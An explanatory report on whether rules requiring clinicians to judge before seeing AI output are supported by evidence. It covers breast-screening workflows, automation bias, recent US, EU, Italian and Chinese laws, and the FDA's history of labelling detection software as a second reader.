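# Rules that require clinicians to judge before they see AI output, and whether the evidence supports them

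## What does it mean for the clinician to go first?

Hospitals and screening programmes use artificial intelligence (AI) to help interpret medical images, test results and patient records. In most of these uses a clinician stays in charge, and software trained on large numbers of past cases provides a second opinion, such as a mark on an image, a risk score or a suggested diagnosis. Some device authorisations and local policies require clinicians to reach their own judgment before they consult the software. The worry is that a doctor who has already seen the software's answer may stop looking for their own.

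A requirement that the clinician go first is an order rule, meaning it fixes whether the clinician or the AI assesses the case first. A review rule instead obliges a clinician to check the output or make the final decision, whatever the order. A radiologist who signs a report that the software drafted can satisfy a review rule, but a clinician-first order rule requires the radiologist to assess the case before seeing the draft. People use phrases like "human in the loop" for both kinds of rule, which hides the difference. The question is whether the evidence supports order rules at all, for which clinical tasks, and with how much added time, missed disease and false alarms.

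### One mammogram, five arrangements

Breast screening shows the differences well because researchers there have tried nearly every arrangement. Suppose a 58-year-old woman with no symptoms attends a screening appointment in Germany. A radiographer takes four X-ray images, two of each breast, and one shows a small, faint mass with slightly ragged edges. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the next steps when no AI is involved. Two radiologists read the images independently (double reading). If either finds something suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist in a consensus conference. If the finding still looks suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for further tests such as ultrasound.

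In a clinician-first workflow, the radiologist reads the images without the software's marks or scores and records a judgment. The software's output then appears, and the radiologist may revise. Regulators also call this sequential or second-reader use. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration for makers of detection software, describes the output as appearing immediately after a conventional reading. Eisemann and colleagues studied a version of this workflow, called the "safety net", at German screening sites. If a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the software had rated it highly suspicious, an alert appeared with the region marked, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it. Among the 260,739 women in the study's AI group, the alert appeared for 2,233 examinations and radiologists accepted it for 1,077, so the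 radiologist's first judgment stood in slightly more than half of these disagreements. No alert appeared when the radiologist judged a mammogram suspicious and the software did not.

In a concurrent workflow, the AI output is available throughout the reading. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of AI in mammography, two of which used this workflow, one in Córdoba, Spain, and one at three American academic sites. Radiologists could call up the software's heat maps and scores whenever they liked, and its output did not count separately toward the decision. Our radiologist might study the ragged edge for half a minute before looking at the heat map, or go straight to the heat map. The order depends on habit, so two colleagues using the same product may work in different orders.

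An AI-first workflow shows clinicians the output before they make their own assessment, which may then start from it. Fujioka, Tsukada and colleagues (2024) describe a strong form in *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*, where the software analyses the images and picks out candidate regions, from which the radiologist makes a diagnosis. They expect this to save a lot of reading time but think that it requires very accurate software and faces regulatory hurdles. Pre-filled reports are a milder form. According to vendor information on the medical-imaging site Grand Challenge, one mammography product drafts the report for examinations that it rates normal with very high confidence. If that software overlooked our mass, the radiologist would start from a normal report already in the file, but could still delete it and ask for a recall.

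In AI triage, software determines which cases people read, how many readers each case gets, or how soon it is read. The most limited version only changes the order. For example, the device consultancy Innolitics lists an American product that flags suspicious mammograms so that radiologists can read them earlier. The Swedish MASAI trial, reported by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, used AI to set the number of readers. Software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For our mammogram, the score would determine whether a second radiologist looked at the mass, but radiologists would still decide whether to recall the patient.

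Triage need not reveal how the software classified each examination. In the simulation described in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, the software passed on both the examinations it classified as suspicious and those it could not classify confidently, and the radiologist read them without knowing which was which. But a radiologist who knows that the software has removed the clearly normal examinations still knows something about those that remain.

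In the fifth arrangement, no clinician reviews the individual case. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist reading them. MedTech Dive reported that every other examination still goes to at least one radiologist. The certificate covers only organised screening, not diagnostic work or patients with symptoms (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). If the software classed our mammogram as clearly normal, no radiologist would see the mass in that screening round. Human control shifts to the site level, where a monitoring system tracks detection rates, recall rates and equipment changes, and returns the whole site to full radiologist reading when the figures leave set limits. Vara calls the product "Autonomous Triage". The name fits its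 effect on a programme's workload, but a woman whose mammogram is classed as clearly normal is assessed by AI alone.

### Going first, deciding last, and judging blind

A clinician can decide last in any of the first four arrangements, so an assurance that "the doctor makes the final decision" does not specify when the clinician sees the AI output. Some device labels set separate conditions for the order of reading and for the clinician's own review. The intended use of Overjet's program for finding dark areas around the roots of teeth, as reproduced by Innolitics, specifies a "concurrent read" and adds that the device does not replace the dentist's own complete review.

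A clinician can also be involved without deciding last. Sossavi and colleagues describe triage designs in which a very high score triggers a recall without a radiologist's agreement, and others in which either the software or a single radiologist can force a recall. More commonly, the software replaces one of the two human readers, and another radiologist settles disagreements. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* models this design and classes decision-making authority as remaining with the radiologist. That is right for disagreements, but when the software and the first radiologist both clear the images, the case closes after one human reading instead of the two it would get under double reading.

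Independence is a further property, meaning that each party judges without seeing the other's answer. The software usually does. In the German study, it computed its predictions for every woman soon after the images were taken, and the system displayed them only to radiologists who had chosen the AI viewer. The software therefore often finishes first even in a clinician-first workflow, where "first" means that the clinician judges before seeing the output. The workflow protects the independence of the clinician's initial judgment, but not of a judgment revised after the output appears.

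Some designs keep the human readings independent by hiding the AI output from the people making them, so it makes little difference whether the software runs before or after they read. In the British GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two people read each mammogram, a third settled disagreements, and none of them could see the AI result. When they had decided against recall but the software recommended it, two or three senior readers looked again, this time with the software's regions of interest in view. In Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists also worked blind to the AI results, and a high enough AI score sent an examination to the human consensus conference even when no radiologist had flagged it.

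Real protocols mix these properties, so loose descriptions of them can mislead. *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026), a physician's newsletter, sums up MASAI in its title. The risk score did come first, and readers could see it on their worklists and on the image monitor. But where the software had also marked suspicious regions, the radiologists read the images without the marks and then again with them. MASAI therefore used triage to allocate readers and was clinician-first only for the marks. For the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, readers were also told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false positive, which pushed them toward recall even though the decision formally remained theirs. The second radiologist could also see the first one's assessment, so their readings were not independent. In the German study, alerts came after the radiologist's reading, but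 a "normal" tag appeared in the worklist before it. Anyone who cites either study for or against an order rule needs to say which AI output they mean.

The content of the output matters separately from its timing. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) distinguish descriptive support, which highlights or measures features, from diagnostic support, which proposes an answer. An outline around our mass directs attention to it, while the words "probably benign" offer a conclusion. A rule that hides all AI output until the clinician has judged treats both types alike, and it is not obvious that it should.

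### The vocabulary of error

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a test or reader flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears. In the final MASAI results, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with standard double reading. Most of the missed cancers were interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next round. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

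The recall rate is the percentage of everyone screened whom the programme calls back for more tests. (In machine learning, "recall" means sensitivity.) Because few women at screening have cancer, false alarms outnumber cancers even when specificity is above 98%. In Lång and colleagues' earlier analysis of MASAI, radiologists recalled 861 of the 39,996 women in the AI group (2.2%) and found cancer in 244. The other 617 had further tests but did not have the disease. A change in reading order could raise sensitivity by making readers more willing to recall women, so sensitivity and the recall rate need to be interpreted together.

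Most of the argument about order relies on two psychological concepts. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, even when it is wrong. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, illustrate it with a radiologist in a busy session who sees that the software has flagged nothing, signs the report quickly and misses a small mass. Anchoring is the tendency for the first judgment a person sees or makes to pull later judgments toward it. In one of their examples, a radiologist is initially concerned about a lesion's edges but drops the concern after seeing a low malignancy score. In another, which involves no AI, the radiologist remembers a harmless cyst in the same place and fails to notice that the lesion has grown and changed. This second example points to a problem with clinician-first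 rules. Judging first protects clinicians from anchoring on the AI's output, but it also anchors them to their own judgment, which a correct alert then has to overcome.

### Who can make the order binding

An order of reading can come from several kinds of authority. Ranked roughly by legal force, they are:

1. Statute binds whomever the legislature names, whether developers, hospitals or clinicians. The European Union's AI Act belongs here, although its formal title is "regulation", because the EU's legislature enacted it.
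2. Regulation, which an agency makes under powers from a statute, binds the businesses and people under that agency's authority. American rules for image-detection software, for instance, oblige the manufacturer to show that the device improves readers' performance when they follow the instructions.
3. Device labelling binds mainly the manufacturer, who may market the product only for its intended use, meaning the purpose and manner of use that the regulator authorised. The order can sit in that wording: the FDA authorised QuantX, a program for breast MRI, as a "second reader" in 2017, as RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI* records. How far a label constrains an individual clinician varies between countries.
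4. A programme standard binds the sites and readers that take part in an organised programme. Germany's breast screening rests on a binding national guideline.
5. A payment condition binds whoever claims the money, and the usual penalty for ignoring it is not being paid.
6. Professional guidance, such as the European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations in *ESR Essentials*, does not bind clinicians directly. It can still inform a court's view of the standard of care, the conduct that the law expects of a reasonable clinician in the circumstances.
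7. Hospital policy binds the hospital's own staff, through their contracts and their permission to practise there.

The middle of this ranking varies by country because a public insurer's payment terms may themselves be regulations. Official-looking documents can also be less binding than they appear. The FDA's 2022 guidance describes test designs for second-reader and concurrent devices, but the agency states that the guidance does not bind the public or the FDA, and that "should" in such documents indicates a recommendation.

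A rule's legal force is also a poor guide to how much it affects a radiologist's daily work. A hospital's viewer settings have the least legal force of the instruments listed, but if they hide the AI output until the radiologist saves a first reading, they enforce that order more effectively than most statutes could. Permission at a higher level does not oblige anyone at a lower level to allow the software. Vara's certificate lets the company sell software that clears mammograms on its own, but the company acknowledges that some screening guidelines do not yet permit its use.

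## Do laws require the clinician to judge before seeing the AI?

California, Texas and Arizona have passed laws on AI in medical care or health insurance, Utah's government has published a draft, and the European Union, Italy and China have their own rules. None of them expressly requires a clinician to judge before seeing the AI output. Most either require a person to check the output or forbid using software alone to do a clinician's work, and several require someone to tell the patient about the AI.

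Some US states may still have a law that expressly requires clinicians to judge before they see AI output. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that legislators introduced more than 280 AI bills affecting health care in the first half of 2026, and that 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July. The United States has no comprehensive federal framework for medical AI, so a hospital group that works in several states has to check each state's law separately.

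| Type of rule | What it requires | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Order rule | The clinician judges before seeing the output | None of these laws |
| Review rule | A person checks the output or makes the decision | Texas SB 1188; Arizona HB 2175 (insurers only); Italy's Law 132/2025; Utah's draft |
| Protection of discretion | An institution or manufacturer leaves people free to reject the output | California AB 1979; Article 14 of the EU AI Act |
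| Ban on AI acting alone | Software may not do work reserved to a licensed person | California AB 1979; China's rules on online care; Utah's draft, outside supervised agreements |
| Disclosure duty | Someone tells the patient about the AI | California AB 3030; Texas SB 1188; Italy's Law 132/2025 |

Rules that protect clinicians' discretion need their own row because they demand less than rules that require review. A hospital can leave its radiologists free to disagree with the software even if none of them checks its output.

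### Checking a record, checking a denial

Texas requires clinicians to review what AI produces, but not to reach their own judgment first. SB 1188, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis, including for recommendations drawn from a patient's medical record, if they stay within the scope of their licence. They must review every record created with AI to the standard that the Texas Medical Board sets for medical records, and they must tell patients that they use the technology. If the woman with the small, ragged mass had gone to a clinic in Texas, her radiologist could have opened the software's draft report first, checked it against the images and complied in full.

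Arizona's HB 2175 uses stronger language, but it applies to insurers' payment decisions and does not change how a radiologist reads a mammogram. Before a health insurer denies a claim or a request for prior authorisation on grounds of medical necessity, its medical director must review the case individually. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source, which would include software. The law does not require the director to judge the case before seeing the software's recommendation, and the word "solely" leaves room to give that recommendation considerable weight.

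Disclosure laws have even less effect on whether clinicians judge before they see AI output. California's AB 3030, passed in 2024, requires health providers to include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human in any message about a patient's clinical information that generative AI wrote. Neither is required if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message, which gives clinics a reason to have someone check the text after the AI writes it. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* notes that, outside such messages, the state's main statute on medical practice does not require doctors to tell patients that they use AI.

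### How California rewrote AB 1979

California's AB 1979 was first written as a near-total ban on using AI for clinical judgment, but was later reduced to a duty to leave clinicians room to think. Assembly Member Mia Bonta wrote the bill, and the California Nurses Association, a union, sponsored it. The Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026) summarises the text of 19 March 2026, which would have barred hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices from using AI for any activity requiring a licensed professional's judgment. Interpreting a mammogram is such an activity, so the ban would have applied even if the radiologist read the mammogram before consulting the software.

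The 9 April version instead prohibited using AI for tasks that "replace" professional judgment. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences licenses therapists and clinical social workers, and in its *Bill Analysis* (2026) its staff recommended supporting the bill if the author amended it. The Medical Board of California recorded "significant opposition" to the word "replace", and its list of the bill's opponents included the California Radiological Society, the hospital group Kaiser Permanente and Epic, which makes medical-records software. The word would have been hard to apply. For example, software that lets a screening programme use one radiologist instead of two replaces one person's judgment while supporting the other's.

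The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979* (2026) proposed amendments for a hearing on 21 April, and two days later the bill had new core provisions. According to the California Assembly's *AB 1979*, an analysis for the floor vote, the amended bill required institutions to ensure that no clinical decision was "based solely on the output" of a clinical decision support system, and that a licensed professional exercised independent professional judgment "when reviewing and approving" a decision based on that output. Clinical decisions included assessing a patient's condition, educating families and handing a patient over to a colleague. Violations also counted as unfair competition, with civil penalties of up to $2,500 each.

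This was the strictest review rule in the bill's history, because somebody had to exercise judgment on every such decision. But it did not require clinicians to judge before seeing the AI output. It described software producing an output, a decision following from that output, and a professional then reviewing and approving the decision, which is closer to an AI-first workflow than a clinician-first one. The word "solely" also made the rule easy to avoid, since a radiologist who glanced at the images and then adopted the software's answer could say that the decision was based partly on their own reading.

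The wording then weakened in stages, as shown by the official digests of each version collected in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026). Legislators first changed "exercises" to "retains the ability to exercise" while keeping the ban on decisions based solely on AI. By 2 July they had also removed that ban. An institution now had to "take reasonable steps" to ensure that a professional retained the ability to exercise independent judgment in caring for a patient "whenever that care is informed by the output". In exchange, the July text prohibited using AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves to a licensed person. The Medical Board of California's analysis of this version listed the board's position as neutral. Kaiser Permanente and the radiologists' society still opposed the bill unless its author amended it further.

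Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 on 30 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), adds section 22758.5 to the state's Business and Professions Code. It keeps the July duty almost word for word but changes the definition of a clinical decision support system. The definition now covers AI whose predictions, classifications or recommendations aid decisions about the timing of care, diagnosis or treatment, and it excludes appointment booking and payment processing. Like most California statutes signed in the autumn, it should take effect on 1 January.

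Between April and September, the duty changed from ensuring that professionals exercised judgment to taking reasonable steps so that they could. The duty falls on the institution. A radiologist who accepts every output without thinking does not put the hospital in breach, provided the hospital took reasonable steps to let them exercise judgment. A hospital that allowed twenty seconds per mammogram, or disciplined anyone who disagreed with the software, would find it harder to show that it had taken such steps.

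The ban on AI acting alone has more practical effect. California already allows only licensed natural persons to practise medicine, and the Medical Board of California interprets this to mean that AI may not diagnose or treat a patient. Software like Vara's, which clears normal mammograms on its own, would very likely violate the new section. The other four arrangements for reading the mammogram could comply, including the one in which the radiologist starts from the software's answer.

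### The veto of protection for overriding AI

If a clinician's independence means being free to reject an output, it matters what happens to one who does. The nurses' union sponsored a second bill to address this, AB 2575, and National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* presented the two as a pair. The June version, printed in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026), barred employers from retaliating against a worker in direct patient care "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on," the output of a decision support system. Workers could complain to the state's Labor Commissioner. The bill also barred developers and hospitals from arguing in court that a clinician's failure to override the software relieved them of liability.

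AB 2575 also became narrower as it moved through the legislature. The April version, according to the California Assembly's *AB 2575*, would have required institutions to tell staff that they were authorised to override the output when they judged that doing so was appropriate for the patient or necessary to meet the standard of care. By June, the bill had replaced that notice with an inventory of the software in use, available to staff on request. The late-August version listed in LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026) contained only the provisions on retaliation and liability.

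Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed AB 1979. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he objected in his veto message that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards beyond that office's expertise. The message did not discuss the liability provision. The objection has some force, because deciding whether an employer punished a nurse for overriding a sepsis alert or for giving poor care requires judging the care. But without the vetoed bill, AB 1979 protects an "ability" without giving the person who uses it a dedicated remedy. Other employment and professional law still applies, and licensing boards keep their existing powers.

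Newsom also vetoed SB 903, which would have let an AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a licensed professional to interpret the result. He thought the restrictions were too broad, including the requirement of direct approval for routine screening determinations. The professional's interpretation would have come after the software's score, so this bill was also a review rule. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, counts seven wins for the unions among the nine AI bills they pushed. Both of the vetoed bills would have protected health care workers.

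### Utah's draft definition of a real review

One weakness of review rules is that a person can "review" something by clicking a button. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tried to address this in draft language it published with Representative Dave Shallenberger on 24 November 2026. The draft is for the 2027 legislative session, has no bill number, and is "not set in stone", according to the office. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) quotes its main provisions.

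The draft sorts clinical AI by what the software does before a clinician decides. An assistive system may draft notes or suggest a diagnosis, but no clinical action follows without a licensed provider's "affirmative decision". A directive system follows an approved protocol and acts before the provider reviews its work. An integrated autonomous system makes diagnoses, gives treatment or writes prescriptions without meaningful review. Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a regulatory mitigation agreement, a temporary contract with the state that subjects the company to regular audits. Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals already runs under such an agreement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes these agreements as adjusting how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period.

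The draft counts a review as meaningful only if a licensed provider assesses "the specific output for the specific individual" before the patient receives it, with the power to alter or refuse it. Five practices do not count:

- looking at only a sample of the outputs;
- looking at an output after the patient has received it;
- confirming merely that the system ran or that somebody completed a form;
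- letting an output go ahead by default unless a clinician stops it;
- giving the review to a clinician whose workload, time or information does not allow a proper judgment of each output.

These exclusions would rule out much of what is now treated as human oversight. Vara's certified product monitors a screening site's detection and recall rates in place of individual reading. That monitoring would not count as review of an individual mammogram. Sending out normal reports at five o'clock unless a radiologist objects would not count as review either.

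But the draft requires only that the clinician review the output after the software produces it and before the patient receives it. It does not matter whether the clinician formed an opinion beforehand. A radiologist who opens a pre-filled report, compares it carefully with the images and has time to rewrite it gives a meaningful review. The fifth exclusion comes closest to the concern behind clinician-first rules, because it deals with reviewers who are present but not judging. It does so by limiting workload and supplying information. The draft takes no position on whether this works as well as hiding the output, which is a question for experiments.

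The draft would also require hospitals to record in writing, for each tool, who may act on the output and when a clinician must review or overrule it. A hospital could use that document to require clinicians to judge before seeing the output, but the draft does not oblige it to.

### Europe and China

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the rule that most directly addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and it mentions the bias by name. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard, override or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias. Most diagnostic imaging software counts as high-risk because an outside body has to assess it as a medical device.

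The EU's legislators addressed this problem by requiring awareness of it and the power to override the system, but they did not require clinicians to judge before seeing the AI's output. The same article is much stricter about systems that identify people remotely by face or other biometric features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match from such a system until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. So the legislators knew how to require separate human judgments, but did not require them for medicine. Even the biometric rule only has people check a match after the system has made it.

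The duties also do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies them to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date by up to a year.

Article 7 of Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, treats AI as support for prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the choice of therapy, and always leaves the decision to medical practitioners. An Italian radiologist must therefore make the final decision, but may look at the AI output at any time. The article also gives patients a right to know that AI is in use.

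Under China's 2022 national rules for supervising online diagnosis and treatment, doctors must verify their identity before seeing patients online, and AI software may not impersonate a doctor or provide care in a doctor's place. The rules are particularly strict about prescriptions, which the treating doctor must issue personally and AI may not generate automatically. They do not prohibit an online doctor from reading an AI-suggested diagnosis before talking to the patient.

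### What "independent judgment" requires

Some of these laws may implicitly require clinicians to judge before they see the AI's output. California's AB 1979 protects "independent professional judgment", and in one ordinary sense a judgment is not independent if the clinician formed it after reading the software's answer. Radiologists use the word in that sense when they speak of independent double reading. If the word has the same meaning in AB 1979, hospitals would have to let clinicians judge first.

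The bill's purpose gives this reading some support. To explain why the state needed the law, Bonta cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had support from a systematically biased model. She concluded that having a human in the loop is "not a panacea". Those clinicians were presumably free to reject the model's output, so a law that only preserved that freedom would do little about the harm she described. The drafting history is a further argument for this reading. The April version tied independent judgment to the moment of "reviewing and approving", after the output had appeared, and the legislature removed those words. The signed text covers the whole of a patient's care, including the part before anyone opens the software.

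The weaker reading, that a clinician needs only the freedom to reject the output, is better supported. The statute protects judgment in care that the output already informs, which implies that the clinician has seen it. The statute also requires the hospital only to preserve the clinician's ability to exercise independent judgment. Even if "independent judgment" meant a judgment made before seeing the output, no clinician would have to make one.

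Other wording from the same legislative session also suggests that AB 1979 does not require clinicians to judge before seeing AI output. A passage in AB 2575, which legislators later deleted, would have told workers that they could override an output if their "independent professional judgment" found this necessary to meet the standard of care, and an output must exist before anyone can override it. California law is also explicit when it requires a sequence. Another section of the same code requires an appropriate "prior examination" before a doctor prescribes, and AB 1979 has no comparable word. The Governor of California's signing announcement, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), put the measure under the heading "Empowering doctors to make the final call", which describes deciding last.

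The stronger reading would also have consequences that the legislature probably did not want. The statute's definition of decision support includes systems that help decide the timing of care. An alert that a patient may be developing sepsis, or a flag that moves a suspicious scan to the top of the list, is useful because it arrives before a clinician has considered the case. Requiring a prior judgment would remove that benefit. The legislature had already dropped the word "replace" under pressure from hospitals and radiologists, so it probably did not intend the word "independent" to impose a more disruptive rule.

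A more modest version of the stronger reading is harder to dismiss. Once a radiologist has seen the software's mark on a mammogram, they can no longer judge those images without it. A viewer that displays the mark automatically therefore takes away that ability, and "retains the ability" could plausibly cover the loss. On this view, a hospital would not have to impose a clinician-first workflow, but a reasonable step might be to provide a setting that hides the output until the radiologist asks for it. The argument applies better to images than to alerts, and the setting would cost most hospitals little. No court has considered the argument because the section has not yet taken effect.

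Arizona's phrase "independent medical judgment" also seems not to require a medical director to judge before seeing a recommendation. The law forbids the director to rely "solely" on somebody else's recommendation, which would hardly be necessary if the director had to form a view before seeing one. Under the current wording, a hospital or insurer that wants its clinicians to judge first will have to find that obligation in a device's labelling or a programme's standards, or write it into its own policy.

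## How does a device approval fix the order of reading?

American device labelling has contained clinician-first instructions since at least 1998. In June of that year, the FDA approved R2 Technology's M1000 ImageChecker, which scanned film mammograms with a laser and marked suspicious areas on a video monitor. FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record states that the device was intended to draw the radiologist's attention to those areas "after the initial reading" was complete. FDA (1998), a press office paper for staff answering public questions, described the routine. The radiologist read the films in the conventional way, switched on the ImageChecker, looked at the highlighted areas and then rechecked them on the original films.

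This routine targeted signs of cancer that were visible but overlooked. The FDA estimated that for every 80 cancers American radiologists found in screening, they missed about 20. They overlooked visible signs in roughly half of those 20, and in the other half the signs looked benign. Marks on an image can help with the overlooked cancers because they send the radiologist back to places the first search passed over.

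The FDA reported that the ImageChecker raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88, citing the manufacturer's studies of more than 40,000 mammograms. *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Burhenne and colleagues, 2000) contains figures that probably come from the same research. The researchers collected 427 earlier mammograms from women whose later screening found cancer. Panels of radiologists, working blind, judged that 115 of these had warranted a recall, and the software correctly marked 89 of the 115 (77%). The recall rates of 14 radiologists did not rise significantly after their sites installed the software (8.3% before, 7.6% after).

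That 77% may explain the FDA's figure. If the software marks 77% of the ten or so overlooked cancers in every hundred, the total comes to just under 88. In that case the improvement was a projection that assumed radiologists would act on every correct mark. Neither account describes radiologists who saw the marks from the start, so the evidence could not show that reading unaided first was better.

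### Second Look and the argument for reading first

In January 2002, the FDA approved a competitor, Second Look, which printed small copies of the mammogram on paper, with ellipses around possible masses and rectangles around clusters of calcium specks. Under the instructions in FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002), the radiologist was to review the films, decide whether the woman needed further tests, and only then look at the printout. The first two key warnings in FDA's *Second Look™* overview were to review the films "in the usual manner first" and not to drop a concern just because the software had left that area unmarked.

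Together, these warnings meant that the software could add a suspicion but never remove one. The FDA relied on this when it concluded that radiologists who followed the labelling were no more likely to miss a lesion than radiologists without the software. A radiologist who keeps every concern from an ordinary reading cannot end up with fewer findings, but this reasoning assumes that the first reading is as careful as it would be if no software followed.

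The manufacturer's first study estimated how many missed cancers the software might have caught. Seventeen institutions supplied mammograms that radiologists had read as normal or benign up to two years before the screening that led to a cancer diagnosis. In 177 of them, at least one of three radiologists reading blind would have ordered further tests at the site of the later cancer. Second Look marked 62.7% of these. The investigators then discounted the marks, because a radiologist might look at a marked area and still dismiss it. For example, they counted a mark as a one-in-three chance of further tests if only one of the three panel radiologists had picked out that cancer. After this discount, they estimated that the software could have reduced missed cancers by at least 26.2%, or about 80 out of a possible 306.

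In the second study, ten working radiologists read 3,946 screening mammograms and then reassessed each one with the printout. They ordered further tests for 657 women before seeing the marks and for 20 more afterwards. In 92% of cases, they estimated that the extra step added no more than a fifth to their reading time. The FDA called the increase in tests clinically insignificant in its summary, but told the public in its overview that the device "does increase the need" for extra imaging and biopsies.

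One result in this study complicates the safety argument. In the months before the study, the same radiologists ordered further tests for 13.3% of women. During the study, they did so for 16.6%, before seeing any marks. The FDA treated the gap as normal variation between periods. The radiologists could also have read differently because they were in a study, or because they knew that the software would follow. The figures don't show which explanation is correct, but if the last is, a first reading with software waiting differs from a reading without software. Here the radiologists ordered more tests, but in a busy clinic they might order fewer.

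Like the ImageChecker research, the Second Look studies had no group that saw the marks from the start. The same order nonetheless spread to other images, including chest CT, where the FDA described a version of the ImageChecker as software that looks for lung nodules after the radiologist has reviewed the scan. Two reviews, *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* and *The Current State of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging and Nuclear Medicine*, went further and stated that the FDA "requires" the user to interpret the images first. By 2008 American sites were using such software for 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, although later research found little or no benefit from it.

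### How a test design becomes a rule

In its guidance for makers of detection software, which dates from 2012 and reached its current form in 2022, the FDA lists the timing of the marks among the factors that may affect how well clinicians perform. Manufacturers usually test these products by having a group of clinicians read the same cases with and without the software. The order in that test reaches the label in five steps:

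1. The manufacturer decides how it wants clinicians to use the product, for example as a second reader or concurrently.
2. It designs the test to match. For a second reader the FDA suggests a sequential study, in which each clinician judges a case alone and the marks can then appear immediately, in the same session. For a concurrent device it suggests a crossover study, in which clinicians read the cases once without the software and once with the marks available throughout. The two sessions should be at least four weeks apart, so that readers do not remember the cases.
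3. The manufacturer has to show that clinicians perform better with the device when they follow its instructions.
4. The tested protocol goes into the labelling.
5. If the manufacturer later wants to sell the product for use in a different order, it may have to go back to the FDA with new evidence.

A second-reader label records the reading order in which the manufacturer showed a benefit. It does not mean that anyone tested another order and found it worse.

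The sequential study should cost less. If ten radiologists each read 300 mammograms, they open a case 3,000 times in a sequential study, taking the second look in the same sitting. In a crossover study they open a case 6,000 times, in two blocks at least a month apart. A manufacturer with little money would have a reason to choose the sequential design and accept the second-reader label that comes with it.

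We can only infer from the designs that manufacturers reasoned this way, and there are reasons to doubt that cost was the main cause. The ImageChecker's label is fourteen years older than the guidance. Later manufacturers also sought concurrent labels despite the longer study, presumably because hospitals want software that saves reading time. Technical limits do not explain the early labels well either. At sites using Second Look, staff put the printout into the case folder before the radiologist began, so concurrent reading was possible.

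The sequential design also has a scientific weakness. Some of the improvement it measures may come from looking at the image twice, because clinicians use the software only on the second look. For second-reader devices, the FDA also accepts a comparison with double reading by two clinicians, which is a harder test because the software is measured against a second clinician.

### The 2020 reclassification and the move to concurrent use

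Until 2020 the FDA kept this kind of software in class III, its highest risk class, where each product needs a full premarket approval. An order in the Federal Register, *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), moved software that marks possible breast cancers, lung nodules on X-rays and tooth decay into class II. Makers of class II devices can usually file a premarket notification, or 510(k), showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The order, which also covered the ImageChecker, took effect on 21 February 2020.

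Since 2020, American regulation has required manufacturers of these devices to meet a list of special controls in exchange for the lighter procedure. One requires the labelling to include "a detailed description of the intended reading protocol", and another requires it to describe training in that protocol. The regulation does not prescribe a protocol, so the manufacturer chooses the reading order based on its evidence. When a commenter asked whether the new category included software that shows its marks during the radiologist's normal review, the FDA replied that it probably did.

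A commenter on the FDA's proposed order asked for periodic retraining so that users would keep to the appropriate way of reading. The agency refused because it judged that labelling and initial training would deal with the risk of misuse. It also declined to require data from routine use, noting that it had received no device reports about these products in ten years. The lack of reports is weak evidence that radiologists were following the label, because a radiologist who looks at the marks too early and misses a cancer has not seen the device malfunction and has little reason to file a report.

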